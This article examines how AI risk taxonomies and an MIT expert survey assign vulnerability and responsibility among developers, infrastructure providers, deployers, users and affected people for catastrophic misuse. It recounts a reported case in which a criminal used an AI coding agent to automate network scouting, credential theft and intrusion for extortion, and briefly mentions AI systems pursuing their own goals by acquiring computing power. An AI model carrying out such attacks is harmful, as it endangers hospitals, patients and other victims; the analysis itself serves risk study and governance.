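# How AI risk frameworks classify developers, infrastructure providers and affected people in catastrophic misuse

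## How AI risk taxonomies sort harms and actors

Governments, standards bodies and researchers write AI risk frameworks to list the ways AI can cause harm and to settle who should address each one. Most frameworks sort the organisations and people around an AI system by role. A developer trains the model, an infrastructure provider supplies computing power or data, a deployer puts the model into a product or service, and an affected stakeholder bears the consequences, often without using AI at all. These roles are important for catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm on a very large scale, for instance through biological weapons or cyberattacks on essential services. The person who commits such an act will not follow guidance, so the duties fall on other people, and the framework's categories help determine which people.

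A smaller crime can involve the same parties. In August 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a cybercriminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and extort money from international targets. A coding agent is a program that writes and runs code by itself when given instructions. The criminal used Claude Code to automate scouting networks, harvesting login details and breaking in. The operation may have reached 17 or more organisations within a month, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency, according to The Japan Times (2025), and the compromised records included health care data.

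Suppose one of the health care victims was a hospital. The attacker chose the hospital and gave the instructions. In this case Anthropic was both the model developer, which trained the model, and the application builder, which turned it into a coding agent. A cloud host ran the machines on which the model worked. The hospital lost control of its records, and its patients lost their privacy. A regulator was responsible for any rules on protecting health data and selling AI.

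A taxonomy can sort parties by who caused a harm, who suffered it, or who could or should have prevented it. In this case, the attacker caused the harm, using the model as an instrument, and the hospital and its patients suffered it. More parties could or should have prevented it, and most of them neither wanted the harm nor suffered it. They include Anthropic, which disrupted the operation after finding it, the cloud host, and the regulator. The hospital also belongs in this group, since it was a victim with some power to protect itself. A party that can prevent harm may not have a duty to do so. For example, a cloud host can cut off a customer without having any duty to monitor what the customer does. Much of the confusion in this field comes from using a taxonomy built for one of these questions to answer another.

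### Sorting by cause and by domain

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks for *The AI Risk Repository*, a database led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They classified the risks in two ways, each time testing an earlier scheme on the data and changing it until it fitted.

Slattery and colleagues' causal taxonomy has three variables. *Entity* is the source of the risk: a human, an AI system, or "other" where the two interact or the source document is unclear. *Intent* separates expected outcomes of pursuing a goal from unexpected ones. *Timing* records whether a risk occurs before or after deployment. They took "after deployment" to mean once end users have the product. The hospital attack is human, intentional and post-deployment, which is the most common combination in the database, at 18% of all risks. Overall,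 the frameworks attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and place 62% after deployment and 13% before it.

Slattery and colleagues recorded the cause that each document presented as the main one, so these percentages reflect what framework writers have written about rather than how often a harm occurs or how bad it is. Outside coders have not tested whether they would sort new risks in the same way.

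A bigger difficulty in sorting actors is that the single category "human" covers a developer's poor choice of training data, malicious design, and improper use by a customer. If a company releases a model with weak safeguards and a criminal exploits it, the company's part is human and perhaps unintentional, the criminal's part is human and intentional, and nothing in the scheme connects the two. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge a related simplification. Many risks arise from people and AI systems together, and their "other" category, which holds about a fifth of the coded risks, captures this only roughly.

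The domain taxonomy sorts the same risks by the kind of hazard or harm, into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 7% | 52% |
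| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 26% | 78% |

The headings mix harms, perpetrators and failures of prevention, although Slattery and colleagues describe this as a classification by effects. "Discrimination" happens to a victim, "malicious actors" are perpetrators, and "governance failure", a subdomain of socioeconomic harm, is a lapse by the bodies that should have prevented another harm. Answers to the three questions about the hospital therefore sit side by side as categories in one list, and neither taxonomy has a field for the victim or for the party with a duty to act.

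Catastrophic misuse falls mainly under subdomain 4.2, "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". This subdomain covers using AI to write cheaper or more effective malware, to develop or improve weapons (autonomous, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive), and to use weapons for mass harm. About 60% of the documents mention it, and only unfair discrimination appears in more. It is broad enough to include both a ransom demand to a clinic and an engineered pandemic, although the people who could stop one have little to do with the other. The Claude Code operation belongs in 4.2 by its method, but its aim puts it in 4.3, which covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, including blackmail.

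The weapons and cyberattacks subdomain overlaps more awkwardly with subdomain 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which covers systems whose abilities, including cyber-offence and weapons development, raise their potential for mass harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which put the 24 subdomains to a panel of 272 experts, gives a rule for telling the two apart. A harm goes under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could come about through any of misuse, misalignment or accident. The paper adds that an AI system helping someone to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, and that the repository's coders put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain.

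The rule is workable, but it splits one event between two entries. The break-in at the hospital is a *use*, which directs attention to the attacker and the defences, while the model's skill at breaking in is a *property*, which directs attention to the developer who trained and tested the model. Anyone assessing cyber risk who looks up only 4.2 will find the crime but may miss the developer, who is best placed to measure the model's capability.

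### Sorting by accountability

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), short for a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI, begins with the people who made the technology. It sorts risks by accountability: whose actions led to the risk, whether those people were a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. The method comes from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a failure and branch on yes-or-no conditions until they have covered every possibility. *TASRA* starts from the condition that AI has harmed a whole society. A "no" ends the search, and a "yes" leads to the next question.

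| Question | Answer | Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Trading algorithms from many firms interact in the 2010 "flash crash" |
| Do the creators expect a major impact on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected | A research prototype finds an unforeseen use |
| Do the creators expect a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. Worse than expected | A popular product creates problems and solves them only for its users |
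| Do the creators intend the AI to harm anyone? | No | 4. Wilful indifference | A firm accepts misinformation as a side effect of profit |
| Are the creators primarily state actors? | No | 5. Criminal weaponisation | Terrorists build AI to inflict harm |
| | Yes | 6. State weaponisation | A state deploys AI in war |

The branches are exhaustive by construction. Critch and Russell acknowledge that this proves little, since sorting harms by whether they fell on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be exhaustive. They defend the scheme on the grounds that accountability bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might work. Type 1 supports their argument because it gives harms for which no single group is to blame their own category, whereas the MIT causal taxonomy tends to put them under "other".

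Misuse by a customer fits the tree less well. An attack on one hospital is too small for it, so this example assumes the same attack is repeated across hundreds. The model developer is the unified creator. It expects its product to have a major effect on society and, we assume, foresees a substantial risk from criminals, but it does not intend the harm. The event is therefore type 4, wilful indifference, the same category as firms that pollute for profit. That seems wrong for a company that looked for the abuse and stopped it. If the attacker counts as the creator instead, having assembled the attacking tool, the event is type 5. If the developer had never expected its model to matter much, the event would be type 2. The same crime can thus be classified in three ways, depending on whom the assessor calls the creator and what that creator expected.

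Critch and Russell consider such customers in their discussion of type 5, where they imagine someone repurposing delivery drone software to carry explosives. They also propose a remedy, using the example of a developer who wants to publish a tool that describes pictures without letting strangers use it to study individuals. The developer could add a filter that rejects unacceptable pictures, then scramble the combined program so that nobody can remove the filter. The cryptographic methods for doing this were too inefficient to be practical in 2023. Although the criminal is accountable for the harm, this remedy leaves the developer to prevent it.

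### Hazard, exposure, sensitivity and coping

Neither scheme describes the victim in any detail. For that, risk analysts can borrow from disaster research, where a working group of the United Nations has agreed a set of definitions. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause injury, damage or disruption. Exposure is the situation of people and assets that lie in its path. Vulnerability is the set of conditions that make them susceptible to its effects, and capacity is the strengths and resources they have for managing it. Disaster risk is then a function of all four:

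risk = *f*(hazard, exposure, vulnerability, capacity)

Coping capacity is the part of capacity that people use to manage adverse conditions, and recovery means restoring livelihoods, health and assets afterwards.

Work on AI often groups these concepts differently. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the expert survey, divides vulnerability into exposure and sensitivity and does not include coping capacity. Exposure is the extent to which an actor's people, operations and assets "interact with or are dependent on AI systems". Sensitivity is the extent to which the actor would be harmed, directly or indirectly, if the hazard materialised.

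An attack can show why that omission matters even if it did not involve AI. On 26 October 2026 a cyberattack hit the University of New Mexico Health System. Staff were told to unplug every desktop computer and take mobile devices off the hospital Wi-Fi (Greig, *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*, 2026). Those connections left the system exposed. It was also highly sensitive to disruption, because it has the state's only Level 1 trauma centre (the highest grade of emergency care), only burn unit and only children's hospital, and it treats a large share of New Mexico's uninsured. It cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics (SecurityWeek, *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients*, 2026). EMS1's *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (2026) also mentioned a claim that patient and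 employee data had been stolen.

The hospital coped by sending ambulances to other health systems in Albuquerque and Santa Fe for about two hours, and it began restoring its own systems late that afternoon. Its coping capacity therefore depended partly on its neighbours. A hospital with the same computers and patients but no other emergency department within reach would get the same score for exposure and sensitivity, but could expect much worse disruption.

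These ideas need care when applied to attackers instead of floods. If exposure means an organisation's own dealings with AI, a hospital that has never bought an AI product counts as unexposed, even though a criminal's coding agent can reach it through an ordinary network. It seems better to measure exposure to the hazard, which here is the attack. In misuse, high sensitivity can also raise the chance of an attack as well as the harm it causes, whereas it doesn't affect the chance of a storm. For example, an extortionist may pick a hospital because a victim that cannot stay offline is more likely to pay.

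### Roles and organisations

The MIT AI Risk Repository defines seven roles without ranking them, and most fit along the AI supply chain, which runs roughly from infrastructure to the public. Infrastructure providers supply computing power, cloud services or data. General-purpose AI developers use these to create foundation models, which can perform many tasks, and specialised developers build systems for particular applications or industries. Deployers put AI into products or internal processes, and users rely on it without changing it much. Affected stakeholders feel the results indirectly. Governance actors make or enforce the rules at every stage.

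One organisation may be a developer, an infrastructure provider and a deployer at once. Google holds all three positions because it trains the Gemini models, rents out computing power through its cloud business, and builds the models into its own search and office products. Each position gives it different ways to prevent misuse. As a developer, it can test a model for hacking skill before release and train it to refuse. As an infrastructure provider, it can see which customers rent unusual amounts of computing power, including those who run somebody else's model. As a deployer, it can set terms of use, watch for abuse and close accounts. If a framework gives heavy duties to developers and light ones to infrastructure providers, an assessor has to add up the duties attached to each position to work out what Google must do.

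The hospital can also have more than one role. It is an affected stakeholder when a criminal uses an AI agent to steal its records, and a deployer if it uses an AI system to sort its own X-rays.

Attackers are the hardest to classify. None of the seven roles is "threat actor", the usual term for whoever carries out an attack, so on a literal reading the criminal with a Claude Code account was an ordinary AI user. With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, an attacker may also own the machines, adapt the model and build the tool around it. The attacker is then infrastructure provider, specialised developer, deployer and user at once, and will ignore any duty written for those roles. The remaining points of control are the original developer, before release, and the defenders of the attacker's targets.

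## The MIT Delphi study of who is exposed and who must act

In a study published in June 2026, Saeri and colleagues asked AI experts to score each of the seven roles twice on each of the 24 risks, once for how vulnerable the role is and once for how responsible it is for addressing the risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds, see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own. Researchers use this method where hard data are scarce. Experts can correct a misread definition between rounds, and anonymity prevents well-known experts from having extra influence.

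### Who answered the survey

The 272 panellists came from 37 countries. Each needed either at least two years in a relevant job (for example, at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a policy think tank) or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Most had both. The team emailed people from a database of conference attendees and published authors, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks, and opened a public form for volunteers. It could track responses only to direct invitations and nominations, where 163 of 826 people (20%) completed the survey.

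In September 2025 the panellists gave their first ratings and could add their reasons. In October they saw histograms of everyone's ratings, the written comments and summaries of those comments, and could change their answers. The team repeated the exercise in November. It pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave a rating unchanged. All three rounds were completed by 214 panellists (79%).

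Of the panellists who gave their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations. Twelve panellists worked for governments and nine for frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. The panel later assigned most of the responsibility to these two groups, which made up less than a tenth of its members. About 79% of panellists came from North America or Europe, and only two came from Africa. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues state that it did not influence the data, the analysis or the reporting. Two of the paper's co-authors list the bank as their affiliation.

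For most questions, panellists rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise. Eighty-four claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, compared with 163 for lack of transparency and 34 for environmental harm. The severity and role ratings for weapons and cyberattacks therefore come from at most 84 people. That category covers malware, autonomous weapons and pathogens, so a specialist in any one of these could rate the whole category.

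### What counted as a catastrophe

MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the survey, has published the wording of the severity question. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was to occur from a given risk over the next five years. The researchers adapted earlier scales to describe every level for ten kinds of harm, four of which matter most for misuse.

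| Level | Physical harm | Infrastructure | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Brief, local outage at most | Under $10,000 | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | City-wide power cut | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Several towns lose services, hospitals cannot function | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
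| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Several cities without power, national internet blackout | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Several countries without power | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy |

The Claude Code extortion of 2025 ranks low on this scale. A single ransom of up to $500,000 counts as a minor financial loss. If all 17 organisations had paid that much, the total of $8.5 million would have counted as substantial, two levels below a catastrophe. An attack that stopped a hospital from functioning would also rate as substantial, even if nobody paid.

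The scale has a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. The researchers first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but in a trial run with six experts, testers pointed out that some risks already cause more damage than that in a year. The researchers then raised the threshold to $100 billion without changing the top of the severe level.

The wording also does not specify whether a catastrophe must be a single event. One panellist who commented on weapons and cyberattacks read $100 billion over five years as $20 billion a year, and wrote that attacks involving AI already cost far more than that. On this reading, thousands of ordinary crimes add up to a catastrophe. Another expert could have given the same points to a single engineered pandemic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that panellists may have imagined different routes to the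 same level. The average of their answers is therefore a poor guide to the chance of a million deaths for anyone planning for biological weapons.

It is also unclear whether the experts rated all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI. A panellist commenting on a different risk raised this problem. The survey question referred to harm "from" the risk and did not specify a comparison. If a gang used a coding agent for an extortion it could have carried out with older tools, one expert might count the whole loss and another might count nothing. Work on misuse often focuses on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, but the survey did not ask for it.

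### How severe the panel thought misuse would be

The panel put weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe risks. The "business as usual" column assumes that organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks, while the last column assumes they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
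|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Mean severity is an expected value. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the shares of points that the experts gave to the five levels, then

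mean severity = 1*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅

For weapons and cyberattacks, the catastrophic level has a score of 5 and received 21% of the points, so it contributes 1.05 to the mean of 3.49. The other 79% of the points must average about 3.1, close to "substantial". The panel therefore typically expected serious but limited harm, with about a one-in-five chance of something far worse. Competitive dynamics, the risk that a race between developers leads them to release unsafe systems, has the same mean but a smaller chance of catastrophe, so the probability is more useful than the mean when preparing for the worst case.

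All panellists, whatever their expertise, could also choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk at most 12.5%, so these results reflect real concern, but nearly three-quarters of the panel left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three.

Experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would lower the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by nine percentage points, a relative reduction of about 43%. For competitive dynamics, the relative reduction was about 58%. Experts may have thought some risks were easier to reduce, or believed that work on them had already begun. Risks with higher initial estimates also had more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot separate these explanations.

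They also described the mitigations in only one sentence, because they feared that a more specific description, such as a share of national income, would anchor the experts' answers. As a result, the experts had different policies in mind. One panellist thought the pragmatic response to AI cyberattacks was for all sides to have the same capability, so that attack and defence reach a kind of balance. The panellist compared the attacks to earthquakes, which people cannot stop but can prepare for and rebuild after. A colleague who pictured strict limits on access to hacking tools would have been rating nearly the opposite policy. The 12% therefore does not estimate the effect of any particular policy.

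### How far to trust the probabilities

The interval of 15.1% to 27.5% comes from bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the experts' answers and measuring how much the average changes. It shows how much the result depends on which experts answered. It does not show whether the group as a whole is too worried or too relaxed.

The experts may have overestimated the risks. Those who volunteered for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts, and they rated only their own fields, where they may be most concerned. Saeri and colleagues cite research comparing subject experts with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities. The researchers still chose subject experts because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack.

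The 21% estimate is hard to compare directly with those from earlier forecasting tournaments, which ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. One of those tournaments set the threshold at 800 million deaths, so most of the gap could come from the definition. The researchers describe their results as consistent, to within a factor of ten, with forecasting platforms, and cite a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is weak support because the question's threshold is lower than the study's for deaths and higher for financial losses. A factor of ten is also a wide margin, since a forecast of just over 2% would count as consistent with 21%.

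These doubts matter because Saeri and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from the probabilities. They write that under many risk frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable and would probably require action. The frameworks they cite are US dam safety guidelines. Engineers can draw on records of past dam failures, but there is no record of AI-assisted attacks that killed a million people. Elsewhere, they more carefully describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and the probabilities as a summary of belief, which seems the better reading. The ranking of weapons and cyberattacks near the top is better supported than the 21% figure because it appears in both the severity ratings and the vote on top concerns.

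### How the panel rated the seven roles

The vulnerability score ran from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable) and combined exposure with sensitivity. According to *Vulnerability*, a page of charts from the MIT project, the score reflects who is likely to feel the impact, not who should act.

Panellists rated each actor's responsibility from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The rating covered three things: how far the actor should lead efforts to address the risk (obligation), how far it has the specialised skills and resources to do so (capability), and how far it causes or contributes to the harm (causal influence). Because panellists gave one score for all three, actors can receive the same score for different reasons. A regulator might receive a 5 because it has a strong obligation to prevent AI-assisted attacks, even though it does nothing to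 cause them. A developer that releases a model with weak safeguards might also receive a 5, because it contributes to the harm and has the skills to reduce it.

The researchers took the roles from US and Australian government standards and adjusted them through discussion and testing. Users and affected stakeholders had the highest vulnerability ratings, with medians of 4 to 5 across nearly all the risks. General-purpose and specialised developers typically received 3 to 4. They face lawsuits, reputational damage and regulatory action, while the direct harm falls mostly on other people. Infrastructure providers had the lowest ratings, with a median of 2 for most risks.

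The responsibility ratings were largely the reverse of the exposure ratings. General-purpose AI developers and governance actors received medians of 4 to 5 across most risks, while affected stakeholders received 2 to 3. One panellist argued that stakeholders lack the power to reduce the risks and that giving them responsibility would misplace accountability. Agreement on the high rating for general-purpose developers was particularly common for malicious use and for the safety of AI systems. Saeri and colleagues explain that one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard built into it can reduce all of these risks, whereas a deployer or user may act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst harm.

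The panel judged infrastructure providers the least vulnerable role overall, but did not consider them largely safe from the misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The other three exceptions were environmental harm, attacks on AI systems themselves, and dangerous capabilities. One panellist saw suppliers as targets because stealing a leading model becomes more attractive than building one as training gets more expensive. A cloud company that stores a model's parameters would be an obvious target for such a theft.

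How responsible the panel considered infrastructure providers is less clear. In discussing their results, Saeri and colleagues first describe the providers' responsibility as comparatively low, and later as moderate to high across many risks. A score of around 3 might fit both descriptions, but the ratings are too imprecise to settle what a cloud company should do about misuse. The company could cite the first description to justify doing little, while its critics could cite the second to demand much more.

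One panellist who rated weapons and cyberattacks ranked responsibility differently from the general pattern. This expert based the ranking on who controls the systems involved in an attack and who can repair them. The expert therefore put deployers first, because they manage access keys, networks and incident response. Specialised developers rank alongside them if their products enable cyber operations, robotics, or biological and chemical work. General-purpose developers, infrastructure providers and governance actors rank one step lower.

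That order makes sense if the deployer is the target, or runs the service that the attacker is abusing. It makes less sense if a criminal downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, because there is no deployer who could intervene. The survey put both cases, along with state weapons programmes, in a single row. Saeri and colleagues accept that such broad headings may hide important differences, but they kept them because splitting the 24 risks further would have made an already long survey unmanageable.

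### Which sectors the panel thought most vulnerable

Panellists also rated 14 sectors, adapted from the standard North American industry classification. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable across most risks. National security stood out for misuse, and the panel agreed on medians of 4 to 5 for its vulnerability to weapons and cyberattacks and to dangerous capabilities. One expert warned that attackers using AI may target the armed forces and that an AI failure there could set off a wider international crisis.

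Saeri and colleagues defined "national security" narrowly as the armed forces, including the US National Guard. They placed police and public health agencies under public administration, and hospitals under health care. A government preparing for an engineered pathogen would therefore have to look at all three sectors. National security has the most striking rating, but it includes neither the doctors nor most of the officials who would deal with the outbreak.

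Other groupings cause similar problems for cyberattacks. Power and water companies share a sector with shops and warehouses, so they all get the same score. Cloud companies probably belong to the information sector, which includes data processing. A cloud company can therefore be in one of the most vulnerable sectors while having the least vulnerable role. This is partly because the information sector's highest ratings were for disinformation and loss of privacy, which affect publishers and broadcasters more than data centres.

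The overall ranking helps little in choosing whom to protect from crimes like the Claude Code extortion. None of the kinds of victim that Anthropic reported belongs to the three sectors ranked most vulnerable. Religious institutions, for example, fall under "accommodation, food and other services", which generally received medians of only 2 to 3.

One panellist objected to that low rating because the sector also includes civil society organisations, which hold data on some of the world's most vulnerable people. The panellist cited the 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross, which compromised the personal data of more than 515,000 people, including missing people and those separated from their families by conflict or migration. The low ratings went to sectors that use less AI, but using less AI does little to protect a charity from an outside attacker.

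Health care received a median of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. The extortion case is close to loss of privacy, although the survey defined that risk as AI systems leaking or inferring personal data. A hospital planning for extortion would do better to start with how long it can work without its computers than with its sector's ranking.

### The moral hazard argument

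Saeri and colleagues argue that the separation between the people exposed to AI risks and the organisations responsible for those risks gives developers a reason to take too little care. They call this moral hazard, the economists' term for taking more risks because someone else will bear the losses, as when a driver parks less carefully after buying full insurance.

The argument starts with what safety costs a company. A developer that delays a release, restricts a dangerous capability or protects its model from theft pays for doing so and may lose ground to a rival. Most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Suppose a safeguard costs the developer *c* and reduces society's expected losses by *B*, and the developer would bear a share *s* of those losses. Society gains from the safeguard whenever *B* > *c*, but a developer that looks only at its own costs will pay for it only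 if

*s* × *B* > *c*

If the safeguard costs $50 million and prevents $1 billion in expected losses, it is well worth having. But a developer that would bear only 2% of the losses would save $20 million, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. A developer that would bear 10% would save $100 million and would buy it. Competition raises *c*, because the cost then includes customers who leave for a less careful rival. Each developer might prefer that all of them take the precaution, but none wants to go first.

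This argument implies that voluntary action will not be enough. Governments can raise *s* by making developers liable for harm or requiring them to carry insurance, or they can order developers to adopt the safeguard. Transparency rules can also help by letting outsiders see which companies are skimping on safety. The researchers add that developers may press governments for weaker rules. The two groups that the panel held most responsible could then fail together, when each should be making up for the other's weaknesses.

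Saeri and colleagues note that the same gap between who is exposed and who must act exists in aviation, medicines and nuclear power. Passengers suffer most when an aircraft fails, and patients when a drug has dangerous side effects, but engineers, manufacturers and regulators have the main duty to prevent these harms. Few people would want passengers to have that duty, since they cannot inspect an engine. These industries connect the two groups through mandatory standards, enforcement, liability, and public expectations of very low risk.

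The gap in the ratings is therefore not evidence of moral hazard. A similar survey about aircraft would probably rate passengers as highly vulnerable and manufacturers as highly responsible, but that would not show that manufacturers have no reason to build safe planes. Whether moral hazard exists depends on *s*, and on whether regulators can compel a company to act when *s* is small. The survey did not measure either. Saeri and colleagues base this part of their case on economic theory, on panellists' comments about race pressures, and on their own judgement that comparable rules for AI are new or missing.

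The ratings suggest that *s* is well above zero for developers. Their vulnerability of 3 to 4 reflects liability, reputation and regulation, which also give aircraft makers a reason to take care. By the vulnerability scores alone, infrastructure providers should have the weakest incentive to take care. But they are rated more vulnerable to weapons and cyberattacks than to other risks, so this argument is weaker for the risk where a careless cloud company could do the most damage.

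Misuse also differs from most aviation accidents because a criminal chooses to do harm, and the product may be working as designed. An aircraft manufacturer is usually answering for a fault in its own product. One panellist, writing about discrimination, compared a general-purpose model to a knife. If the law held knife makers more responsible than attackers, the panellist argued, the makers would end up producing blunt knives, and determined attackers would use clubs instead.

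The knife comparison is a fair warning against safeguards that ruin a useful product. It is less convincing for catastrophic misuse, because a knife maker cannot see how customers use its knives, while a company that runs its model as an online service can watch for abuse and close accounts, as Anthropic did. It is also not obvious that someone without the skill to make a biological weapon has an alternative, as an attacker without a knife has a club. The comparison is closer for open-weight models, since the developer cannot see how people use them after downloading them.

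TechTarget, a trade publication, reported in its coverage of the survey that most AI governance frameworks are voluntary or set out only general principles, with limited means of enforcement. That supports the researchers' judgement. It also found that cybersecurity and misuse receive attention sooner than fairness or the effects on jobs, because they fit existing security rules and are easier to assign to an owner. Its example was a US executive order on voluntary government access to advanced models before release, which followed reports about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Governments may therefore close the gap for weapons and cyberattacks earlier than for other AI risks, but a voluntary scheme does not put a reluctant developer under the kind of pressure that an aircraft maker faces.

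National rules also have limited reach. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's summary of the survey, the researchers point out that the world may still be at risk if one country regulates AI with dangerous capabilities but others do not. Someone using a model from a country without strict rules can still attack a hospital in a country that has them.

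## Disputes over the study's seven actor categories

The MIT survey's seven roles were meant to cover everyone without overlapping, and each was meant to have its own pattern of vulnerability and responsibility. The ratings depend on that last condition. If "infrastructure provider" covers two kinds of company that differ greatly in what they can do about misuse, a single score may not describe either of them.

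Panellists could explain their ratings in writing, and some objected to the roles themselves. Saeri and colleagues published three to five comments for each risk, favouring ones that were clear and concrete, made a distinct point, and reflected a pattern among several experts. The comments date from the second and third rounds, so the writers had already seen other people's answers. They show the range of reasoning on the panel but not how many experts held each view. Because the comments are anonymous, two objections may come from the same person.

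### Data suppliers and compute suppliers

The survey counted suppliers of data and suppliers of computing power together as infrastructure providers. Saeri and colleagues concede that the two differ in both responsibility and vulnerability, and that the panel's comments showed this.

To reduce the risk of biological weapons, a company that sells scientific text for training can leave out papers on making viruses more dangerous, but it has no control over the model afterwards. A company that rents out processors can refuse a customer or cut one off years later, though it may have no say over the training data. An expert could reasonably give these companies different scores, but the survey allowed only one score for both.

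Panellists also commented on other kinds of business. One, writing about discrimination, pointed out that cloud platforms decide which models their customers can choose, which checking tools come with them, and at what price. The panellist wrote that many developers simply switch on the bias detection in Microsoft's Azure cloud and trust it to work, which leaves the provider highly responsible. AI agents often reach outside tools through web requests, and another panellist thought the network companies that handle those requests could be pressed to require authentication for sensitive ones.

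The expert who compared AI models to knives took the opposite view and could not see how to hold an infrastructure provider responsible for anything without giving up privacy rights. This is a serious objection to making a cloud company inspect its customers' work. It is a much weaker objection to holding a platform responsible for the models it offers, or a data supplier responsible for its catalogue, which the supplier can check without inspecting any customer.

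The low vulnerability rating has the same problem, because two panellists rated infrastructure providers higher for reasons that don't apply to a firm that sells datasets. One rated them highly vulnerable to governance failure because many AI systems depend on a few very large cloud companies, so one breakdown could spread widely. The other rated them extremely vulnerable to AI systems that pursue their own goals, since control of computing power would help such a system become more capable.

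### Users, victims and criminals

The short role definitions that panellists saw as they answered described an affected stakeholder as an entity "indirectly affected by AI decisions or outputs". One panellist thought this left out people who receive an AI-enabled service, and wanted a separate role for them. A bank that uses a biased system to assess loans is highly vulnerable, the panellist wrote, but the person it turns down is extremely vulnerable and is not the AI user.

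The loan applicant fits the paper's main text, where affected stakeholders include consumers, and employees subject to AI decisions. But the definition that panellists saw covered only indirect effects, and being refused a loan is a direct effect. Some experts may therefore have classed the applicant as a user, like the bank, and others as a stakeholder. The bank is also hard to place, because it meets the survey's definition of a deployer if it builds an AI system into its own lending process.

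The "affected stakeholder" category is just as mixed in cases of misuse. If a criminal steals a hospital's patient records, the category covers both the hospital and the patients. The hospital could have kept backups, trained its staff and divided its network to limit an intruder's access, but the patients could have done none of this. The panel's typical responsibility rating of 2 to 3 for affected stakeholders is probably too low for the hospital and too high for the patients.

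Another objection concerned attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model or stealing the data it holds. The panel rated users as highly vulnerable to these attacks. One expert agreed that users would be harmed but argued that they are not exposed, because the attacks reach the systems of developers and deployers. The expert was wrong under the survey's definition of exposure, which includes depending on AI systems, as users do. The argument is a good one if exposure means being in the path of the hazard, as it does in disaster research.

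The definition also gives no rule for combining exposure with sensitivity, so experts who agree on the facts could give very different ratings. Suppose three experts all score users 1 for exposure and 5 for sensitivity. One might average the two and rate vulnerability 3, another might think severe harm is enough and rate it 5, and a third might think vulnerability requires both and rate it 1. The problem is smaller for loss of privacy, where one panellist raised users' rating to "extremely vulnerable" because they type sensitive information into systems and cannot control what happens to it. Those users are both exposed and sensitive on any reading.

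The user category fits worst when the user is the perpetrator. One panellist complained that others treated users as innocent victims of toxic content, when most of it comes from users prodding the AI to produce it. Saeri and colleagues first report that the panel gave users "moderate" responsibility at most, but later describe users as having moderate to high responsibility across many risks.

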